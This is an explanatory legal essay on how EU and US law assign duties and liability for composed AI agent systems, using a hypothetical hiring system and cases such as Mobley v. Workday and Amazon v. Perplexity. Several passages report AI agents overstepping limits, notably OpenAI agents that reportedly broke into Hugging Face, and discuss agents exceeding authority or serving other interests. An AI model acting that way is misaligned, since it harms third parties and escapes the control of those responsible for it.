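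Suppliers that offer components to the public under a free and open-source licence are exempt from this rule. If the parser were open-source, the builder would have to find its faults without a contractual right to the supplier's help. The exemption does not cover general-purpose models, so a developer that releases its model under such a licence still needs an agreement with the builder. This could be awkward, since the developer may not know who has downloaded the model.

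The European Parliament and Council have strengthened these rules by making breaches punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. But fining companies that fail to make an agreement doesn't guarantee that the agreements they do make will be useful. *Regulating AI Agents* argues that contracts are unlikely to provide all the information and technical cooperation that agents require, even with the voluntary model terms the AI Office may develop. A small builder may have little choice but to accept the terms a large e-mail company offers all its customers.

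Duties can also move from one company to another. Under Article 25(1), an employer or any other third party takes on the provider's duties in three situations:

1. It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
2. It substantially modifies such a system, and the system remains high-risk.
3. It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

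In the hiring case, the employer might offer the system to other firms under its own brand, add a component that scores video interviews, or rank applicants with an office assistant meant for summarising documents. The original provider then stops being the provider of that specific system. Under the amended Article 25(2), it must still help the new provider by supplying technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

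### General-purpose assistants and their terms of use

A recruiter can paste 200 résumés into a general-purpose assistant and ask for the best ten, so many employers will never buy a dedicated hiring system. The Act ties a system's intended purpose to what the provider intends and publishes. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) therefore oversimplifies when it writes that in such cases the user, rather than the assistant's provider, determines the intended purpose and so may take on the provider's duties.

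Under the European Commission's draft, whether an assistant is a high-risk system depends on all the provider's materials taken together. If they present the assistant as useful for almost anything and don't consistently exclude high-risk uses, its intended purpose includes those uses. The assistant is then high-risk from the start, particularly if such uses are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the rest of the materials suggest otherwise. For example, a company that demonstrates résumé ranking on its website could not avoid the high-risk classification by banning hiring decisions in its terms.

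If a provider clearly and consistently excludes hiring as a use of its assistant, the assistant stays out of the high-risk class, and the original provider does not have to cooperate with an employer that uses it to rank applicants anyway. That employer has changed the assistant's purpose and become the provider, so it must produce technical documentation for a product whose workings it cannot inspect, which it almost certainly can't do. A consistent exclusion therefore amounts to a ban on using the assistant for hiring, but the ban depends on someone noticing that a recruiter has used it this way.

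### A service that the agent finds while running

All these rules are easiest to apply when someone has fixed the parts of a system before selling it. But an agent can search a directory for connected services and call one that its builder never selected. For example, while checking an applicant's employment dates, the hiring system might find a background-check service and use the risk score it returns.

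It is unsettled whether this is a "substantial modification" of the hiring system. Article 3(23) defines the term as a change made after the system is on the market or in service that the provider did not foresee or plan in its initial assessment. The change must also affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter its intended purpose.

The builder could argue that nothing has changed. It designed the system to look for services, described this ability in its assessment, and sold software that is still the same, much as a web browser stays the same when it opens a page its maker has never seen. The opposing argument is that the system now scores people with a component the builder has not checked for bias or accuracy. The European Commission lists background checks among its examples of high-risk hiring systems, and its draft treats linked components as one system.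 This second argument seems stronger when the new service affects who gets the job, because the builder expected the system to find services but did not assess this one. It would be much weaker for a service that only converts time zones.

If the call counts as a modification, it is also unclear who made it. The second situation in Article 25(1) is written for a company or person that modifies the system, but here the software selected the service while running. If the law attributes the choice to the employer, which permitted such searches, the employer could become the provider without knowing it. If the law attributes it to the builder, the builder may have to repeat its assessment before the system continues. Either way, there is probably no written agreement with the background-check company that would satisfy Article 25(4).

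*AI Agents Under EU Law* reported in April 2026 that the AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents, their autonomous use of connected services, or changes in their behaviour while they run. It concludes that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways that nobody can trace. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25. Until they appear, the safest course is to limit the system to a fixed list of services that the builder has assessed in advance and whose suppliers have signed agreements.

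Under the rules that the European Parliament and Council adopted, a high-risk system on the market before 2 December 2027 is exempt from the high-risk requirements until its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. One lawfully sold unit extends the exemption to later units of the same type and model, so the builder could sell one copy of the hiring system in November 2027 and keep selling that design afterwards. The recital that explains this rule does not address composed systems, whose suppliers may replace a model or parser remotely. It also leaves open whether switching on the e-mail setting would be a significant design change.

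### How autonomy counts for the model

A model's autonomy can affect how the Act classifies it. Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" have extra duties to assess and reduce dangers that could spread widely through the economy or society. The Act presumes that a model has this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, but the European Commission can designate models below that threshold too. The Commission says that a model's autonomy and its use of connected services can be decisive in that decision.

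The criterion is reasonable as a measure of ability, because a model that can pursue a task through hundreds of steps is more dangerous in the wrong product than one that loses track after five. But it does not measure what a particular builder has allowed the model to do, and the model is identical in both versions of the hiring system.

The voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models, from July 2025, partly closes this gap. *Regulating AI Agents* says that developers who follow it are presumed to comply with the Act, but the Omnibus's recitals state that such codes grant no presumption of conformity. Developers can still rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate to show how they meet their duties.

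A developer that follows the Code first identifies the systemic risks of its model. It must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for others that stem from the model's most advanced capabilities, and the sources of risk to consider include collusion with other AI systems. It then tests the model in ways that bring out what it can do in practice, including inside larger systems with connected services and orchestration code. For an agent, this means observing long sequences of actions towards a goal as well as answers to single questions. The tests involve independent evaluators and should be open-ended enough to reveal unexpected abilities. The developer then decides whether the risk is acceptable, with a margin for uncertainty. If it isn't, the developer must restrict or withhold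 the model.

These tests would cover a model in a loop much like the hiring system's, with access to e-mail and files. They might show that the model could run a convincing phishing campaign, but not that this builder's parser misreads two-column résumés. Unfair rejections at one employer are also not among the four mandatory risks. *Regulating AI Agents* points out that a model's developer cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only with a particular design, set of connected services and environment. The builder has to look for those risks itself, and keep looking after the system is in use.

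### Whether the Act regulates the wrong objects

Kathrin Gardhouse, Amin Oueslati and Noam Kolt argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that the Act's approach is "artifact-centric". It assumes that risks belong to a distinct model or system, which someone can assess before sale and attribute to a particular company. But an agent's risks depend on where it operates, which services it can reach and what permissions it has. These can all change while its provider's stated purpose for it stays the same, so an agent may become more dangerous without any additional duties applying.

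Their second criticism is that responsibility is divided, which they call the "many-hands problem". The model developer knows the model, the builder knows the design and the employer knows the applicants, but none of them sees all the risks. The Act gives each of them a role and depends on them to share information. However, a company that must manage risks may not get information about them in time, or may lack the technical means to monitor and override the agent. Suppliers of connected services are the hardest case, because they are usually not providers of a model or an AI system. The Act relies mainly on contracts to cover them.

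They also doubt that the Act's measures of performance fit agents. Their example is an Anthropic experiment in which Claude ran a small office shop. Claude found suppliers and managed stock competently but repeatedly sold metal cubes below cost. An improved version did better at Anthropic's offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal* it lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation. Article 15 requires accuracy, which presupposes a standard for the correct output, and no single figure would have described such uneven performance. The hiring system has a similar problem, since the employer never learns how well rejected applicants would have done the job.

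*AI Agents Under EU Law* defends the Act's neutral definition and points out that agents meet every element of it, from autonomy to influence on their environment. In this view, an agent's legal treatment should depend on the field it works in, what it does to the outside world, and whose rights it affects. An agent that screens résumés and drafts rejections is high-risk because of its effect on applicants, no matter how its builder has arranged the software.

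The hiring system supports this defence. The Act covers both versions without mentioning agents, and on the Commission's reading the builder can't avoid the Act by dividing the work among smaller parts. A special rule for agents might have made things worse, because a builder could have avoided it by adding an approval screen that nobody uses properly.

The criticism is more convincing for purposes not listed in Annex III. *AI Agents Under EU Law* classifies a programming agent that writes code, runs tests and deploys the result to a test server as not high-risk, although the agent triggers transparency rules and, for some products, cybersecurity law. A hiring system that can only display a list therefore has far heavier duties under the Act than an agent that can change software. If a company also lets its programming agent change live systems, the agent becomes more dangerous but does not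 automatically move into a higher class.

The two papers disagree less than this suggests. *Regulating AI Agents* accepts that the Act applies to agents in principle, but argues that its rules fit them badly. *AI Agents Under EU Law* advises providers to begin with a full inventory of an agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people, most of which lie outside the model and its code. The builder of the hiring system could draw up such an inventory for its six parts before selling the system, but would have to leave out the background-check service, which the builder would discover only afterwards, in the logs.

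## Who is liable when a system is treated as an agent, a product or a service

The EU AI Act gives rejected job applicants no right to sue, so they need a claim under some other law, and their chances depend on how a court classifies the hiring system. Suppose an applicant spent two years off work for cancer treatment, and her résumé explains this. The system's parser has no field for medical leave, so it passes her job dates without the explanation to the ranking function, which deducts points for gaps in employment. Although both parts work as their suppliers promised, the system e-mails her a rejection, and over the next year it rejects nearly everyone else who has had a long illness.

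A court could treat these rejections as a company's own conduct, as the effect of a defective product, or as messages that a neutral service carried.

| Classification | Who pays | What the applicant must prove | Main defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct of the employer, or of a company acting for it | The employer, and possibly the builder | The screening puts people with her disability at a disadvantage | The criterion is necessary for the job, or the builder only supplied software |
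| Defective product, under EU law | The builder, and sometimes a component supplier | A defect, a kind of damage the law covers, and a link between them | The law does not cover her loss, or the defect lies in another company's design |
| Neutral service, under EU law | The service pays nothing | The service did more than carry or store information | It chose neither the message nor the recipient, or did not know of anything illegal |

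### Software as its user's instrument

In agency law, an agent is a person or company that acts for another, the principal, and under the principal's control. Software cannot be an agent in the United States, according to the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of case law by the American Law Institute that courts often follow. It describes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", even when they malfunction in ways nobody expected. If an employer's hiring system rejects an applicant, the law therefore treats the rejection as the employer's own, and the employer can't blame the system as it might blame a disobedient recruiter.

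This rule can help employers. If a human recruiter carelessly deletes an application, the employer is generally liable, even if it chose and supervised the recruiter well. Software cannot be careless in the legal sense, so when a claim depends on negligence, the claimant has to find a person who was careless, such as a manager who bought the system without testing it.

Negligence matters less for the applicant with the gap in her résumé, because some discrimination claims require neither carelessness nor intent. Neither the Americans with Disabilities Act nor EU equality law requires her to show that the software made a decision. Under the Act, she can challenge a criterion that tends to screen out people with disabilities, and the employer then has to show that the criterion is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. EU law similarly requires the employer to disprove discrimination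 once she presents facts that suggest it.

Contract law also attributes a program's acts to a person. Every US state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999. The act uses the term "electronic agent" for a program that acts without a person reviewing each step, but its official commentary describes such a program as its user's tool. Two programs can form a binding contract even if nobody knew about it or read the terms. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 has a similar rule, which applies only if the program's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. So if the hiring system sent a job offer to the wrong applicant, the employer could not escape the contract merely because no recruiter had seen the offer.

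In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. In 2022 the chatbot on its website had told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that a traveller could buy a full-price ticket and claim a bereavement discount within 90 days. Air Canada's actual policy did not allow claims after the trip. In February 2024 British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected the airline's argument, which it read as suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity". It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt about CA$812 including interest and fees.

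The airline said it would comply, and the case appears to have ended there. The ruling is a small-claims decision and binds no other court. The chatbot only gave advice, so the tribunal did not have to consider an action that nobody at Air Canada had chosen. But its reasoning would be hard to avoid in such a case. If a company is responsible for what its chatbot tells a customer about a refund, it would be odd if the company were not also responsible when the chatbot itself refuses the refund.

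### When a software company does its customers' hiring

*Mobley v. Workday* is the closest real case to the hiring system. Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells human resources software, over screening features that he says discriminated against him and other applicants by race, age and disability. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) allowed part of his case to proceed. According to Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Denies Motion To Dismiss Artificial Intelligence Employment Discrimination Lawsuit*, Mobley argued that Workday was liable as an employment agency, an agent of the employers, or an indirect employer. Judge Rita Lin rejected the employment agency argument and accepted the agent argument.

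The possible legal agent in *Mobley* is the company Workday, not the software it uses to do its work. US anti-discrimination statutes cover an employer's agents as well as the employer, so a company that takes over part of an employer's hiring can itself be liable. The ruling is therefore compatible with the Restatement, although headlines about "AI as an agent" can suggest otherwise.

Workday compared its product with a spreadsheet, arguing that nobody would sue Microsoft if an employer sorted applicants in Excel and discriminated against some of them. Lin answered that a spreadsheet does not take part in deciding whom to hire. According to Mondaq's *Mobley v. Workday*, she accepted that spreadsheet programs and e-mail systems are not agents because nobody has "delegated responsibility" to them. Workday's software, by contrast, allegedly performed a traditional hiring function by rejecting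 some candidates and recommending others.

In a passage quoted in *Can AI Discriminate?*, Lin also warned that if software companies were not agents, employers could delegate discriminatory programs to outside software, leaving applicants with little recourse. Nobody would then be liable for intentional discrimination if the employer did not intend to discriminate.

Lin's test depends on what job the customer has handed over, so the same formula can lead to different results. A ranking formula in a recruiter's own spreadsheet is not an agent's work. But if the builder sells a service that uses the formula to reject applicants, the builder may be the employer's legal agent. Both versions of the hiring system could meet the test, because Lin counted recommending candidates as well as rejecting them. The e-mail supplier would almost certainly fail it. The parser's supplier is harder to classify,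 because it does not intend to take part in selection, but the parser's missing field determines who gets rejected.

Lin has since let more of the case proceed. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that on 22 June 2026 she ruled that California's anti-discrimination law could apply to applicants outside the state, because Workday allegedly took part in unlawful conduct from its California headquarters. She also refused to dismiss a claim that the software screens out people through "proxy indicators" of disability or illness, such as gaps in employment history. The parser and ranking function together do almost exactly this. Workday says the claims are false and that its software assesses only qualifications.

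The parties now dispute whether applicants can sue as a group. More than 15,000 people have joined the age discrimination claim, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). On 10 November Workday asked the court to break up that group and refuse broader classes that might include millions of applicants. A hearing is due on 9 March 2027. No court has yet found that the software discriminated against anyone.

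Workday's latest arguments depend partly on how its system is composed. It says that two companies built the three disputed features and trained them on different data, and that each customer chooses which to switch on and how to configure them. It also says that recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject, so a court would have to judge job by job whether Workday acted as an agent. These are reasonable points about proof. An applicant who never learns which features an employer used can't easily show that any of them scored her. But if the court accepts these arguments completely, a company could make a group claim much harder by dividing its product into optional parts.

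Workday also notes that the applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because most applicants for most jobs get one of those two outcomes. It would be more useful to compare how often each group of employers rejected older or disabled applicants, but Bot Mutiny reports that the data the plaintiffs obtained did not include age.

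The EU's Court of Justice closed a similar gap in 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. EU data protection law restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect someone. SCHUFA produced a credit score, and a bank then formally decided whether to lend. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank relied heavily on it. By the same reasoning, the ranking function's score could count as a decision about the applicant even if a recruiter clicked "approve". The applicant could then seek compensation under that law, including for distress, if she proved a breach and resulting harm.

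### A defect that no single part contains

EU product law deals with combined parts more directly than agency law does, but it barely covers this applicant's harm. The new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It explicitly treats software as a product, whether it runs on the customer's computer or the supplier's servers. Earlier products stay under a 1985 directive, which left it unclear whether software alone counted as a product.

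The manufacturer of a defective product is liable even if it took reasonable care. In the hiring case, the manufacturer is the builder. The maker of a component is also liable if the component is defective and makes the whole product defective. A component can also be a connected digital service that the product needs for one of its functions, so the memory and the e-mail service may qualify even though they are infrastructure.

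The combination can be defective even if neither the parser nor the ranking function is. When a court judges whether a product is as safe as people are entitled to expect, it must consider the foreseeable effects of other products that people will use with it, including products connected to it. The builder chose to connect a parser that drops medical leave to a function that penalises gaps, and could have tested them together. The parser's supplier has a specific defence if the defect comes from the design of the larger product or from the builder's instructions. So the liability would fall mainly on the builder, and the applicant would not have to find out which part failed.

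If both the builder and a supplier are liable, the claimant can recover the full amount from either and leave them to divide it between themselves. A small software supplier can agree with the builder in advance that the builder won't reclaim the supplier's share. This agreement doesn't reduce what the claimant can recover.

The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, though the Directive makes this easier. Once she has a plausible case, a court can order the builder to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the builder fails to comply. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and she shows that it is likely. These rules could help a great deal when only the builder can read a system's logs.

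The Directive covers death, personal injury, damage to property, and the loss of data that people do not use for their work. Under its recitals, discrimination and purely financial loss do not trigger liability by themselves. An applicant who lost only a job would therefore have no claim under the Directive, however defective the software. She might have one if the rejection caused medically recognised psychological harm, but she would also have to persuade a court that unfair ranking is a lack of *safety*. The Directive would be well suited to a case in which the same parser and the same kind of ranking function sorted hospital patients, and a dropped line delayed someone's treatment.

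The builder may also be liable for the background-check service that the system found while running, because its liability extends to components that it supplied, or whose connection it authorised or consented to. The builder could argue that it did not consent, since according to the recitals a manufacturer does not consent merely by making a connection technically possible. But selling software that looks for services and connects to them on its own goes well beyond that, so a court could reasonably find consent.

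In the United States, claimants are also trying to use product liability law against AI companies. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026, claiming strict liability, which doesn't require proof of carelessness. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the state also alleged negligence, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance, and sought penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. Because the suit makes several claims, it can proceed without a court first deciding whether ChatGPT is a product.

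### How a neutral service loses its exemption

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a service that only transmits information provided by its customers is exempt from liability for that information if it does not start the transmission, select the recipient, or select or change the content. The e-mail service normally meets these conditions when it delivers a rejection, but the hiring system as a whole meets none of them, because it starts the transmission, selects the applicant who receives it and writes the text.

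A service that stores customers' information, such as the memory, has a different exemption. It is not liable for illegal content that it does not know about, if it acts quickly once it finds out. It can lose this protection if it takes an active role that gives it knowledge of or control over the information. In *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011), the Court of Justice held that a marketplace could lose its exemption by promoting sellers' offers or helping to improve how they were presented.

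If the memory's supplier adds a feature that suggests which former applicants the employer should reconsider, it selects which applications a recruiter will see, even though it wrote none of them. Storing the applications would still be exempt, but suggesting applicants probably would not be. The builder of the hiring system therefore can't make all its functions neutral by placing them on a storage company's servers.

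The model developer is unlikely to be exempt from liability for the text its model writes. The exemptions protect services from liability for what a customer supplied, and the employer supplied only the criteria and permissions from which the model wrote the rejection letter. Even without an exemption, the developer would be liable only if the applicant could show that it had wronged her under some law.

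For the same reason, the exemptions may matter less in a hiring case than their importance to social media suggests. The applicant is complaining about how she was selected for rejection, and the e-mail only told her the result. An ordinary discrimination claim would not reach the e-mail company even without an exemption. The exemption becomes important if a supplier combines functions, for example by selling an e-mail service that also chooses which applicants hear from the employer.

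### The shopping agent that only the user "accessed" Amazon with

*Amazon v. Perplexity* tested whether a visit by an agent is a visit by its user or by the company behind it. Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an optional assistant that can shop for its user. Amazon had told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products were not authorised to use the store. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026), Perplexity declined to add a label to its web requests that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and won a preliminary injunction in March 2026.

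The case depended on how the assistant works:

1. The user asks it to find a product.
2. It takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
3. The servers return instructions on where to click.
4. The browser on the user's computer carries them out and sends its requests to Amazon.

On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted the injunction. On the evidence before it, Perplexity's servers had never contacted Amazon's directly. The hacking law applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, which the court held to mean a person or company. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the court's description of the assistant as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The court therefore held that the user had accessed Amazon, with the assistant's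 help. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary users to criminal charges.

The assistant is still an AI agent, since no person chooses each click. The court used "tool" to mean something that is not a legal person. Even the most autonomous system would be a tool in that sense, so the ruling doesn't show that the assistant lacks autonomy. The judges acknowledged that their ruling was limited, and left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions under other laws, such as tort law.

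In Amazon's dispute with Perplexity over its AI shopping assistant, where the browser ran mattered more than how autonomous the assistant was. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, notes that the court did not settle whether the assistant was closer to a browser's autofill feature or to a human shopper. The court held only that receiving screenshots and sending instructions is not the same as entering Amazon's servers. If Perplexity had run the browser on its own computers, the company might have been the one accessing Amazon, even though the shopper might have noticed no difference.

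A builder could use the same arrangement. If the hiring system's orchestration code runs on the builder's servers and collects profiles from a professional networking site, the builder is probably accessing the site. If the builder moves that code to the recruiter's laptop and sends only instructions, the employer is probably accessing it instead, even though the agent visits the same pages for the same reasons. Deciding by where the code runs may be a fair reading of a law about breaking into computers, but it is a poor way to decide who is responsible for an agent in general.

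*Mobley* attributed software's work to the company that supplied it, while *Amazon* attributed it to the customer. The rulings don't conflict, because the courts were answering different questions. The discrimination statutes extend to an employer's agents, so Lin asked whose function Workday had taken over. The hacking law punishes a person who gains access, so the Ninth Circuit asked who had gained access. The builder of the hiring system could easily be the employer's legal agent under the discrimination statutes and only a supplier of instructions under the hacking law.

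The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's article, expects courts to examine how much a software company helps its users, and to treat the company as the actor once it crosses "some undefined and currently invisible line". He also notes that the ruling leaves users exposed, because Amazon can still forbid agents in its terms of service and a shopper who sends one may then be breaking a contract.

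Amazon's request for the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider failed on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case is now back in the lower court. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, which relies more on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. The accusation could matter because the ruling was limited to the facts before the judges. Amazon also began blocking Muse, Meta's assistant, that same weekend. Amazon has the engineers to do this without winning a lawsuit, but a small website may not.

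### Laws against blaming the machine

Since 1 January 2026, a California statute has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system "autonomously caused the harm". The statute, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* (2026), defines AI much as the EU AI Act does, so it applies to both versions of the hiring system. It could bar the employer, the builder and the model developer from using this defence.

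The statute does not make any of them automatically liable. The California Legislature's *AB 316* analysis explains that a claimant who alleges negligence must still prove a duty of care, a breach of it, and that the breach caused the harm. Defendants can also argue that they could not have foreseen the harm or that somebody else was at fault. So the builder can't blame the model, but it can blame the parser's supplier for dropping the medical leave, and the supplier can reply that the builder should have tested the combination. Arguments that another party was at fault are likely to be the more common defense for composed systems. The law still allows them, which is fair to suppliers who did nothing wrong, but it means the applicant has to work out who was at fault.

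Foreseeability will also be important in California's suit against OpenAI, which the state filed on 16 November 2026 after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Attorney General Rob Bonta dismisses talk of "rogue" AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. At one point he calls it "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face". The state is suing for unfair competition and public nuisance, a doctrine about conduct that endangers the public, so it does not have to treat the software as a legal agent or a defective product.

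*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. That reply may not help it much, because a problem the whole industry knows about is easier to foresee.

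The Trump administration would rather rely on lawsuits like these than write new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety was to make AI's creators liable for what they build. But Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that legal experts doubt current law can do this. The hacking law requires intent, which is hard to prove when an agent chose the action itself. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warned that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human, "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

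Lawsuits are also slow. Mobley first sued in 2023, and the hearing on whether thousands of others can stay in the case will not take place until March 2027. An employer can replace its hiring system several times in four years. The threat of liability can change behaviour before any judgment, but it works best when companies can predict who will pay, and *Mobley* and *Amazon* give them little basis for predicting that.

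Two proposals in Congress would make liability more predictable for some harms. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy want to make developers liable if they do not put reasonable limits on their models' hacking capabilities. A draft bill from Representative Lori Trahan would hold developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care, so claimants could avoid much of the argument about carelessness. But if "developer" means the maker of the model, neither proposal would do much about the hiring system, whose model developer does not know about the missing field in the parser.

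### Whether an AI agent is an actor

Noam Kolt, a critic of the EU AI Act's focus on separate models and systems, thinks lawyers should treat AI agents as actors rather than tools. In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), he defines them as autonomous systems that can plan and carry out complex tasks with little human involvement. He uses economics and agency law to identify problems that people have long had with human agents. An agent may know more than its principal, exceed its authority, serve someone else's interests, or pass the work to a subagent the principal never chose. Kolt does not propose making software a legal agent, and he argues that agency law's usual remedies, such as incentives and monitoring, work poorly on systems that act very fast and whose decisions people can't easily interpret.

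He proposes designing agents that take account of people other than their users, making the agents' operation more visible, and setting clear rules on liability. For the hiring system, taking account of other people could mean checking what happens to applicants as well as whether the employer fills its vacancies. Making its operation more visible could mean recording which service produced each score.

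Eliza Mik, who reviewed Kolt's article for the online journal Jotwell in November 2025, admires it but doubts that the line between tools and actors is clear enough. If actors fall under a different legal regime from tools, lawyers need to know when a tool becomes an actor, and whether autonomy is absolute or a matter of degree. She also questions whether words such as "loyalty" fit software at all, since an apparent conflict of interest may simply result from a badly defined objective, a careless prompt or poor programming.

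Suppose the ranking function's supplier also runs a job board, and the function gives extra points to applicants from that board. Under Kolt's approach, this would be disloyalty to the employer. Mik would call it a software problem and ask who wrote the scoring rule. Her description leads more quickly to the responsible company, but his explains why the employer should have been looking for the extra points. The disagreement matters most when nobody wrote the rule because the model learned a preference from past decisions. It is then much harder to say who is at fault, although Mik is still right that the software will not pay.

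In *Responsible AI Agents* (2025), Deven Desai and Mark Riedl are more optimistic about solving these problems through software design. They argue that an AI agent usually has to act through another program, which can restrict what it does. A bank's interface can refuse a payment above a limit, for example, and a travel site can require the user to confirm a booking. Such controls could make rogue behaviour less likely among AI agents than it is among human agents bound by rules. Desai and Riedl also want developers to use alignment techniques to help users prevent or correct an agent's actions. They oppose legal personhood for AI agents and hold that humans remain responsible for them.

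The e-mail service in the hiring system could follow this advice by refusing to send more than 20 rejections an hour without a recruiter's confirmation. That would have limited the damage from a sudden fault, but it would not have detected the problem with medical leave, because each rejection was a valid message from an authorised customer. A check at each connection can stop a clearly forbidden action, but it will miss an unfair pattern that is visible only across hundreds of permitted ones. The controls also depend on agents identifying themselves, and Perplexity refused to have its assistant do so on Amazon's site.

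*Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes a proposal from a group at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center to sort AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether someone can be held accountable for them, as medieval English law did with dogs, foxes and wolves. A city's chatbot that gives bad advice is like a Pomeranian, whose owner must pay for the damage. A system that ranks emergency patients is like a pit bull, which needs closer regulation but still has an owner. Wolves are dangerous systems with no meaningful human oversight or identifiable owner, and the article gives the Hugging Face attack as one version of that danger. But California had no trouble finding a defendant in that case, since OpenAI built and was running the agents. The hiring system would be harder to place, because the employer uses it, the builder designed it and the parser's supplier left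 out the field, and each has some grounds for saying it is not the owner.

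## How agency can be tested from behaviour

Computer scientists have proposed several tests, based on what a system does rather than what its maker calls it, that might answer Eliza Mik's question of when a tool becomes an actor. Most of them start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that a thing is an agent if treating it as one predicts its behaviour well. Dennett called treating a thing this way the *intentional stance*. The observer assumes that the thing has beliefs and goals, and expects it to do what it believes will serve those goals. The main alternative is the physical stance, which predicts behaviour from the laws of physics and what the thing is made of.

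The physical stance works better for a falling stone, because "it wants to reach the ground" does not explain why the stone follows a curve. The intentional stance works better for a program that plays the board game Go, because "it is trying to win" is short and useful, whereas a mechanical account would be a huge list of numbers. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "start heating when the room is below 20 degrees" and "keep the room near 20 degrees" are about equally simple.

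How well a description predicts a system's behaviour depends partly on who is using it. The builder of the hiring system can read its orchestration code and may predict its behaviour well by treating it as a mechanism, while an applicant can only guess at its goals. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) interprets Dennett as claiming, roughly, that there is no observer-independent truth about whether a system is a goal-directed agent. A calculation can't remove this dependence on the observer, but it requires the observer to write down their assumptions.

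### Comparing a "device" with an "agent"

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's idea into such a calculation. Their "device" description is a table of how likely the system is to make each move in each context, which the observer fills in while watching. Their "agent" description is a list of possible goals, together with the assumption that the system makes the best move towards one of them with some unknown reliability. Each description gives a probability to the moves that the observer saw. If the observer considers the two equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives:

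probability of agency = A ÷ (A + D)

A is the probability of the observed moves under the agent description, and D is their probability under the device description.

In a simplified case, a system has four possible moves and four possible goals. It makes the same move ten times in an unchanging context, and that move is the single best move towards one goal and wrong for the other three.

1. The agent description gives each goal a weight of 1/4. It averages over every level of reliability from 0 to 1, which gives ten best moves out of ten a probability of 1/11. The three other goals add almost nothing, so A is about 1/4 × 1/11, or 0.0227.
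2. The device description gives the first move a probability of 1/4. It then raises its estimate each time the move recurs, to 2/5, 3/6 and so on up to 10/13. Multiplying the ten numbers gives D = 6/1716, or about 0.0035.
3. The probability of agency is 0.0227 ÷ (0.0227 + 0.0035), or about 0.87.

Now suppose the system takes the same ten steps, but the goals are elsewhere and none of the steps serves any of them. D stays the same, but A drops to about 0.0000015 because every step counts as a mistake under the agent description. The probability of agency falls to about 0.0004.

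Good moves across varied contexts are even stronger evidence of agency than repeated good moves in one context. If the ten best moves had come in ten different contexts, the device description could have predicted each one only by chance. D would then be about one in a million, and the probability of agency would exceed 0.9999. The same reasoning applies to the hiring system. A one-line description ("reject anyone below 60") perfectly predicts the version with a fixed cut-off. A table that predicted the model's choices would need a row for every kind of applicant, so a goal such as "fill ten slots with qualified people" may well predict them better.

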